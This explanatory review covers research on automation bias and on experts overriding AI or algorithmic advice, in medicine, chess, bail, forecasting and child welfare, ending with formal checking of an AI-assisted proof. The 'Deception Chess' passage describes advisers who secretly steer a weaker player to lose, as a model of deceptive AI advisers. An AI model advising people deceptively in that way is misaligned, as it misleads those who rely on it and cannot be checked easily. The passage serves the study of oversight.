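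Knowing about AI might protect people in a way that medical experience does not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

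Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unchanged advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors into its advice.

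No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points include two kinds of loss. Some physicians may have followed the advice to a wrong answer on a case they would have solved alone. Others may have been unable to solve the case alone, and only missed the correct recommendation that the other group received. All the physicians had also taken the AI course, so the trial shows that the course did not fully protect them, but not whether it helped.

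### Rejecting wrong advice or rejecting all advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five randomly chosen images.

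On the images with wrong advice, the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, as Liu calculated from the same data. Of the 569 answers that were right before the advice, 82 (14%) were wrong after it. In some of those 82 cases, the dermatologist may only have become less sure, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who lowered her rating of a malignant lesion from 65 to 58 would be scored as going from right to wrong, even though she still leaned towards the right answer.

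Liu compared these results with a study of the same design in which 244 non-experts matched artworks to periods. On the wrong-advice cases, the non-experts started at 51.2% accuracy, almost the same as the dermatologists, but fell to 34.0%. That is a loss of about 17 points, compared with about seven for the dermatologists. Liu treats this comparison as descriptive because the tasks and participants differed so much. A wrong guess about a painting also harms nobody, which may have made the non-experts more willing to follow the advice.

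The dermatologists also held on to their wrong answers. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time, compared with about 31% for the people judging art. In the art study, people who did better after wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how willing they were to change their minds.

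Years of experience had a similar effect among the dermatologists. Those with more years trusted the AI less, relied on it less and kept more of their right answers when it was wrong. Yet years of experience did not correlate with accuracy before or after the advice. Accuracy over all 24 images rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years of experience, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more.

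A study of tutors shows even more clearly that people can follow wrong advice less often without being better at recognising it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Everyone took a short lesson on how to praise students effectively, then judged whether examples of praise were effective. The correct answers came from two senior tutors and a learning scientist. When participants had help, they saw a verdict from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right on 16 of every 20 examples. The table shows how often people were wrong.

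| Participants | Advice | Errors on examples the AI got wrong | Errors on examples the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 51.6% | 25.1% |
| Tutors | AI's verdict | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Lay people | None | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Lay people | AI's verdict | 75.5% | 13.4% |

Wrong verdicts raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the lay people's by about 22, so by this measure the tutors were harder to mislead. But the tutors also rejected more of the right verdicts. Their overall accuracy with the AI was 70%, compared with 74% for the lay people and 80% for the AI alone.

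The figures in the table give a rough value for d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. Tutors overturned 34.0% of the wrong verdicts and 20.6% of the right ones, while lay people overturned 24.5% and 13.4%. Both groups therefore had a d′ of about 0.4, and the tutors were just more willing to overrule the machine. Without advice, the tutors were no better than the lay people at judging praise, so on this task they were not experts in Ericsson and Charness's sense. They were also young, with an average age of 22.

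People with more experience can also use advice better. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary care physicians on middle-ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means the AI tends to lead people to the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, physicians with up to five years of experience 1.2, those with six to ten years 1.1, and those with at least 11 years 0.9.

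A second index, which measured how far people stuck to wrong answers instead of benefiting from the AI, fell from 1.1 for students to 0.68 for the most experienced physicians. These physicians seem to have been better at telling which advice to take, since the index should have risen if they had merely been more stubborn. Primary care physicians see many ear infections, so their years of work may be a fairly good guide to how much they have practised this diagnosis.

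### What the wider evidence says about experience

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Expertise was the factor that these studies examined most often. The review keeps apart three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Benefit from AI.** Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree. Six found that non-experts gained more, and two that experts gained more.
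- **Agreement with AI.** Five studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts, or moved less towards its advice. Five found no clear relationship.
- **Following wrong advice.** Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow it.

The evidence on wrong advice therefore points in one direction, but it is limited to two studies. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that in one of them, by Gaube and colleagues, substantial subgroups of both radiologists and physicians with less expertise in radiology repeatedly followed incorrect advice. A group of experts can do better on average and still include many people who are easily misled.

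Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, so the mammogram experiment, with 27 radiologists, did not qualify. Counting studies also gives a small study that found no difference the same weight as a large one, although the small study may have missed a real difference. Only two of the 45 studies took place during real clinical work, and 12 used simulated AI.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly predicts how readily clinicians accept advice. Caution about the advice is sensible for a specialist who is right more often than the software, because she has little to gain from following it and much to lose. But a clinician who is less accurate than the software is likely to make more mistakes by being cautious, however long she has been working.

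Most of the studies identified experts by years of experience or level of training. One of the nine studies that found similar benefits for experts and non-experts tested whether such measures predict who benefits from AI. In that study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patient had each of 15 conditions. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3.

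The researchers grouped the radiologists by whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they were chest specialists, and whether they had used AI tools. None of these factors, alone or together, reliably predicted who would gain.

A radiologist's accuracy without AI did not reliably predict her gain from it either, though chance can easily make it appear to. If she misreads an X-ray through bad luck, she will probably do better on it the second time, with or without AI, and a researcher who compares the two readings may credit the AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more than stronger ones when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate X-rays for the two measurements. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were still more accurate with it.

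These results are more compatible with the mammogram experiment than they seem. The chest X-ray study measured the overall effect of an AI whose estimates were mostly close to the truth. Estimates less than 20 points off reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while the rare estimates more than 80 points off increased it by about 17 points. An average over all the advice could therefore hide a difference in how well experienced and inexperienced readers cope with serious errors. Dratsch and colleagues made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong and compared beginners with people who had worked for more than 15 years, a much wider gap than a division at six years.

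Skill on the task probably explains part of the protection that experience sometimes gives. A person who can't solve a problem, like many of the trip planners in Liu's data, has no right answer to defend. But skilled people may still give up right answers, as the dermatologists did with one in seven of theirs. Years of experience are a weak substitute for measuring skill, because they may bring more practice at the task, more distrust of machines, or both. Job titles have the same problem, as the tutors showed.

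### When medical knowledge helps and when it cannot

In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University, summarises the results. With these explanations, correct advice improved lay people's accuracy by about 13%, and wrong advice reduced it by about 21%. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did.

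Xu explains that an expert can compare the AI's reasons with what she already knows, while someone with less experience may treat them as part of the evidence. Suppose the AI calls a mole harmless because its border is regular. A physician can look at the border and may also know of dangerous moles with regular borders. A lay person may see only that the border is regular, and find the answer more convincing. Physicians still deferred to the AI, and did so more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Dratsch's radiologists also saw the AI's answer first.

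If the protection comes from relevant knowledge, it should disappear when physicians face something their training doesn't cover. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians on an invented disease. In the first experiment, 105 physicians averaging 13 years of experience saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

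The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the patients with the "high" label but only 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. They rated it 51 for the "low" group and 69.5 for the "high" group.

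In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found that lay people also failed to learn that such labels were wrong. They did not test the two groups side by side, so the physicians may have had some advantage. But the physicians had only the labels and the outcomes to go on, so their medical knowledge could not help them see that a label was wrong.

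The physicians' own decisions made the outcomes misleading, much as the doctor who spread typhoid made his own predictions come true. At the rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the patients with the "high" label would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared only the groups' recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, she would have had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

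## When experts override a machine, are they right?

Experts can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI gave the right one.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, counted how often ear doctors rejected an AI's diagnosis and how often they were right to. Three otology professors and ten residents (doctors still in specialist training) classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a disease marked by a hole in the eardrum, a disease marked by fluid behind it, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a different order, this time with the AI's answer shown. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

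| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | First answer differed from the AI's | Rejected the AI's answer in those cases | Right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 76 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 187 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 236 | 48 | 8 (17%) |

All three groups improved with the AI's help, but none did as well as a person who copied its answers. The professors were the most accurate without the AI and the most likely to keep their own answers, but with it they were less accurate than the senior residents.

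The professors lost little by rejecting the AI's answer 26 times. They corrected the AI 11 times and rejected a right answer 13 or 14 times, a net loss of two or three readings out of 300. Yet they finished with 16 fewer correct readings than the AI. The published counts imply that nearly all the rest of the gap came from photographs on which a professor had given the same right answer as the AI in the first session. In the second session, with that answer on the screen, the professor chose a different one.

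Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to ordinary inconsistency, since the same person can read the same image differently on two occasions. This is plausible because the typical reading took three seconds. But these answers still count as overrides, and with them included, the professors overrode the AI about 40 times and were right in 11 of those cases.

The professors were good at catching the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on five photographs, and the professors gave the right diagnosis in 11 of their 15 readings of them. But they also replaced 27 of the AI's 285 right answers, or 9.5%, with wrong ones. By the break-even rule, even correcting every error can't make up for that when the AI is right 95% of the time. The senior residents caught a somewhat smaller share of the errors but replaced less than 5% of the right answers with wrong ones.

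When professors switched to the AI's answer, they were right 48 times out of 50. Yi and colleagues also suggest that the AI sometimes misled the professors, who wrongly reported fluid behind the eardrum more often in the second session, but at most two of those switches can have introduced a new error.

Three professors are a very small sample, and their 11 successful overrides involved at most five photographs. The answers treated as correct are also open to question. Two otologists labelled all the images, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed, without any further test of whether the patient had the disease. The AI was trained on thousands of other images labelled by the same two people, so it learned to draw the line between the two diseases and "neither" where they did. A professor who drew that line slightly differently would be marked wrong on some images.

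Everyone worked without the AI first and with it three months later, so some of the improvement could have come from practice in between.

### Chess players who kept their own answers

Players at chess tournaments also kept their answers when a much better player disagreed. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, showed 20 positions from past games to 102 of these players in Lebanon. The players judged which side stood better and by how much, choosing from four possible values. Chess programs evaluate such positions almost identically, so there was a clear right answer.

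The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser was a master rated 2335, who was right on 75% of the positions. The other was a casual player who was right on only 15%, which is worse than guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, and the rest knew only that either was equally likely. Each participant could win a $10 voucher if one of their answers, picked at random, was correct.

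Few of these participants were experts by chess rating. Nearly half had no rating, and the others averaged 1490. All of them were weaker than the master, and those who knew his rating could tell that they were.

Even so, when participants disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, the stronger half of the group kept their own answer 52.5% of the time and the weaker half 46.8%. They adopted his answer only about 40% of the time, and in the remaining cases they usually moved partway towards it.

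| Participants | Right before advice | Right after the master's advice | Right after the casual player's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 38.4% |
| Weaker half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 26.1% |

These figures combine participants who knew who their adviser was with those who did not. Anyone who had copied the master would have scored 75%.

Bouacida and colleagues compared each participant's score with what they would have scored by relying on whoever was right more often, themselves or the adviser. With the master's advice, the stronger half fell short of this benchmark by 22 percentage points and the weaker half by 30. The weaker players kept slightly fewer of their own answers than the stronger players did, but they lost more because the answers they kept were worse. Among participants who knew that the adviser was the master, the difference between the two halves was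 smaller and not statistically significant.

Participants who did not know which adviser they had showed no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. A preference for making their own decisions may partly explain why people kept their answers. Those who reported this preference kept slightly more of them, but the link was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

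The adviser was human, so the experiment doesn't show how players treat machines. Bouacida and colleagues note that chess players regard computer analysis as the gold standard, so the players might have followed a program more readily.

Reluctance to take advice from a machine can also grow with use. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI's help. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of its advice as the decisions went on, although the advice was always sound. They were never told whether they or the AI had been right, so the decline was not a response to feedback. The researchers attribute it to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. However, they measured self-rated expertise, and the participants were not finance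 professionals.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

The ear doctors and the AI looked at the same photographs, and the chess players and the master looked at the same positions. At work, an expert may also have information that the machine lacks, as with the professor's broken leg. This is the usual argument for letting people override formulas, and researchers can test it with records from courts, companies and public agencies.

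Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city on the US east coast who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. The judges' only legal aim was to release most defendants while preventing misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention.

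In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode the recommendation 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

It is hard to tell whether judges who overrode the risk score were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues got round this by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. They used how those defendants behaved to estimate what defendants with similar scores would have done if stricter judges had released them too.

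The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores. This is fairer than counting how often a judge departed from the recommendation, since a judge may just be more lenient than the algorithm's designers. A lenient judge who ranked defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm did would perform as well as the algorithm.

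By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The algorithm itself did only slightly better than chance, so a judge could do worse than chance without doing much worse than the algorithm. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct. If it had released only the roughly four-fifths the algorithm recommended releasing, the figure would have been 13.8%. Among the defendants the judges actually released, it was about 16%. The estimate for releasing everyone has a standard error of one percentage point, so the share of judges who did worse than chance is less certain than the share who did worse than the algorithm.

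The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and, for defendants who looked similar on paper, overrode the algorithm about as often. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

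The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants who had no connection to that crime. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among those released.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the evidence about what the better judges do as suggestive, because the sample is small. The data are also too imprecise to identify most of those judges, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the machine would have trouble choosing them, and length of service would not help.

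### Forecasters who adjust sales forecasts

Companies use statistical software to predict how much of each product they will sell, and employees often change its forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. A food manufacturer adjusted 91%. A retailer adjusted only about 8%, but it made 26,000 forecasts every week.

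At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments usually helped. Small ones made little difference, and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin explain that forecasters tend to make a large change only when they have solid information about a coming event, because managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes had no such basis. Some forecasters seemed to make them to show that they were still doing their job, and people can always find a story to explain a random movement in a sales graph.

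Downward adjustments were much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. For example, the software might predict sales of 600 and the forecaster raise this to 650, but the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If the forecasters had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reported the same bias in a later journal article.

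The retailer's forecasters were estimating how much stock would be enough on all but the busiest days, which is more than the shops were likely to sell. Fildes and Goodwin at first judged these figures as sales forecasts, and by that measure the forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters had never defined what they were estimating, and other managers could easily have mistaken their figures for expected sales.

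Overrides in other fields can also look like errors when the person cares about something the researcher doesn't measure. One remedy is to measure the outcome the organisation ultimately wants, such as profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* did this in a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts that went into the company's stock-ordering algorithm than when they couldn't.

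### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates from public records. The county later found that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, often because the system had read entries in a family's records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the staff had done.

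The staff had not followed the faulty scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound, because after an investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to only 15% of the others.

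Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated fewer of these cases only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. In that range, a high enough risk of removal from home triggered a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

Staff could have achieved some of this without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker who ignored the scores and listened to the caller would also investigate more of the underestimated cases, because those children really were at higher risk. But staff apparently used the score as one piece of evidence among several, since the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the algorithm.

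In a follow-up paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) allowed for differences between workers, months and types of allegation. The main result held, although they found a slight automation bias where the supervisor's approval was required. They also warn that the fault depended partly on the features of the case, and staff may have responded to those features.

The staff had good ways to check the algorithm's score. They had heard or read the caller's account, and they could open the same records that the algorithm had misread. They had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, and leave open whether people hired after the algorithm was introduced would do as well.

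This kind of error was unusually easy to catch because the algorithm's data were wrong and the staff had the correct information. The algorithm could also make wrong predictions from accurate data. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides some evidence on this from a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of about six child-protection workers decided which families to visit. The teams could see a similar risk score for some families but not for others.

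Children whose scores the teams could see had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries afterwards, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. Among children with high scores, the teams could pick out those who came to little harm, so requiring them to investigate every high score would probably not have helped. The researchers estimate that teams with the score protected children at least as well as the algorithm could have alone, even on generous assumptions about the algorithm. This estimate is imprecise because no cases in the trial were decided by the algorithm alone.

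The score summarised a family's history, and meeting notes show that teams who had it paid more attention to new information in the latest report. Unlike in the bail court, the extra information was useful here, and most people seem to have used it well. The workers knew what the algorithm left out and had helped to design the tool. They also decided in groups, which may have limited the kind of individual reaction that led judges to make mistakes.

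Workers elsewhere use such scores more selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. Disregarding them is hard to count as an override, since a mid-range score isn't a clear recommendation.

### What 106 experiments found

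*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now old.

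People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better:

| Better alone | People and AI together, compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

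In two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. When people sorted pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI. Because a review is either fake or genuine, each override either corrected an error or introduced one, and since accuracy fell from the AI's 73% to 69%, more than half of the overrides must have been wrong.

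Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This fits the bird experiment, but the researchers did not test it directly. Part of the pattern follows from the break-even rule alone, since a more accurate machine makes fewer errors for people to correct.

Some experiments tested doctors and others tested students or online workers, but the type of participant made no significant difference. A doctor may be more skilled than a student but still less accurate than the AI she is working with, in which case her overrides will tend to lower the combined score, as the ear professors' did.

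The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. Laboratory tasks may also leave out extra information that people have at work. In the child-protection trial, this information came from the latest phone call, which the algorithm could not use. People lose that advantage in an experiment that gives them and the AI the same photograph or review.

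Some tasks have probably also moved from one group to the other since 2023, as newer AI systems have overtaken people at them.

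## Can an expert check a machine that is better than the expert?

Machines overtook people at chess earlier than at most other skilled tasks. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best chess programs, known as engines. A player who overrules a properly working engine is almost always wrong. But an engine can develop a fault, or someone can tamper with it, and then a player who is weaker than the engine has to notice the problem.

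### When good chess advice turns bad

In Chong, Zhang and colleagues' *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023), 100 people each tried 30 chess puzzles online, with AI advice that suddenly got worse partway through. Each puzzle had a forced checkmate in four moves, and participants had to find the best next move. They chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice, and then learned whether that final move was advantageous.

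The engine Stockfish supplied the suggestions and scored the moves. Good suggestions were its top choice, and bad ones were its seventh choice, which always put the player at a disadvantage. For half of the participants, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% were good in the last 10. The other half got the mostly bad suggestions first.

Liu reanalysed the data. The table shows the results for the group whose advice got worse.

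| Puzzles | Good suggestions | Advantageous final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the participants had not become worse at chess. In the first five puzzles after the change, they did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion. They then recovered a little. Of the 48 participants whose earlier scores were high enough for the comparison, only four got back to 90% of their previous level in the last five puzzles.

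These participants were not experts. They only had to know the rules of chess, and Chong and colleagues report no ratings for them. A strong player would probably have rejected many of the bad moves at once. The tournament players in Bouacida and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem and often kept their own answers when a much better player disagreed.

Feedback let the participants notice the change without any skill at chess. Three bad suggestions in a row would occur less than 1% of the time with the good adviser and about half the time with the bad one, so anyone who followed three suggestions and failed each time had a strong reason to stop following the advice. But stopping didn't give them the right move. They could do little better than solve the puzzles alone, which may be why so few of them recovered fully.

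### Choosing between stronger advisers

Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a harder version of the problem in a few games called Deception Chess. A weak player faces a computer opponent, with advice from several people who are much better at chess. Some advisers want the player to win, and others secretly want him to lose. The games were meant as a small model of people who depend on advice from AI systems they can't fully trust.

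In the second game, a man who was new to chess had three advisers rated about 1900, one honest and two dishonest. He played against a program with an official rating of 1400, which the organiser thought was too high. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1900 would expect to score about 95 points in 100 games against an opponent rated 1400. The beginner would therefore very probably have won if he had copied the honest adviser, but he lost.

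He was fairly good at spotting the liars. He said afterwards that he had been sure one adviser was lying, but had not realised there were two liars. When the organiser told him there were two, he named the other with 90% confidence. Yet his decisive mistake was a move that the adviser he distrusted had suggested and the honest one had strongly opposed. He was running out of time and played it immediately.

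The organiser thought the dishonest advisers had a much bigger advantage than in the first game, where the gap in skill was smaller. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so the honest adviser had to rely on general principles. A beginner can't easily tell which principles apply to the position.

One or two games can't show how often people in this situation fail. The player also misread chess notation at times, and he might have lost even if all the advisers had been honest, since nobody played a comparison game to find out. Forum readers disagreed about whether his confusion spoiled the test. Some thought the confusion had nothing to do with deception. Another argued that a real novice advised by experts would be just as confused, and that preventing such mistakes is part of an honest adviser's job.

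### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If the gap in skill is the problem, people might narrow it by learning from the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

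The researchers first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. The program represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it considered worse. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line at least as high a total at every step:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse).

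Among the lists that met this condition, they chose one with as few large weights as possible, so that it would capture a single idea. They kept an idea only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human grandmasters.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four ideas. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody described the ideas to them in words.

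| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn's move to h6 weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid because a queen is worth much more. If the pawn had still been on h7, the same sacrifice would have lost.

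Some superhuman judgement can therefore probably be taught, although the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each idea is one observation. The gain would still be statistically significant, but much less certain. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility, but think that players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway.

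The study also provides little evidence about whether experts can catch a machine's errors. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the machine. A test of that ability would have to include some bad moves that look like AlphaZero's good ones. A grandmaster who has just learned that a queen sacrifice can be sound might be better at recognising an unsound one, or might be more willing to accept it.

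### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check some work that they could not have produced and do not understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

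Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, rather than in an ordinary paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading that many pages at 100 a day would take almost seven years.

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The program's core, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An argument with one invalid step fails, however persuasive it is. The check is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or a machine, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author.

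The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes all odd numbers, the theorem becomes trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but that proof wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

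Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about such proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered them within about a day of the release. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
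| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement and not a different one? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Computers did most of this work. Only the first question needed a mathematician's judgement, and it concerned a short statement rather than 17 million lines of proof. The statement came from a shared library, so the communities did not have to rely on Alpöge's own version.

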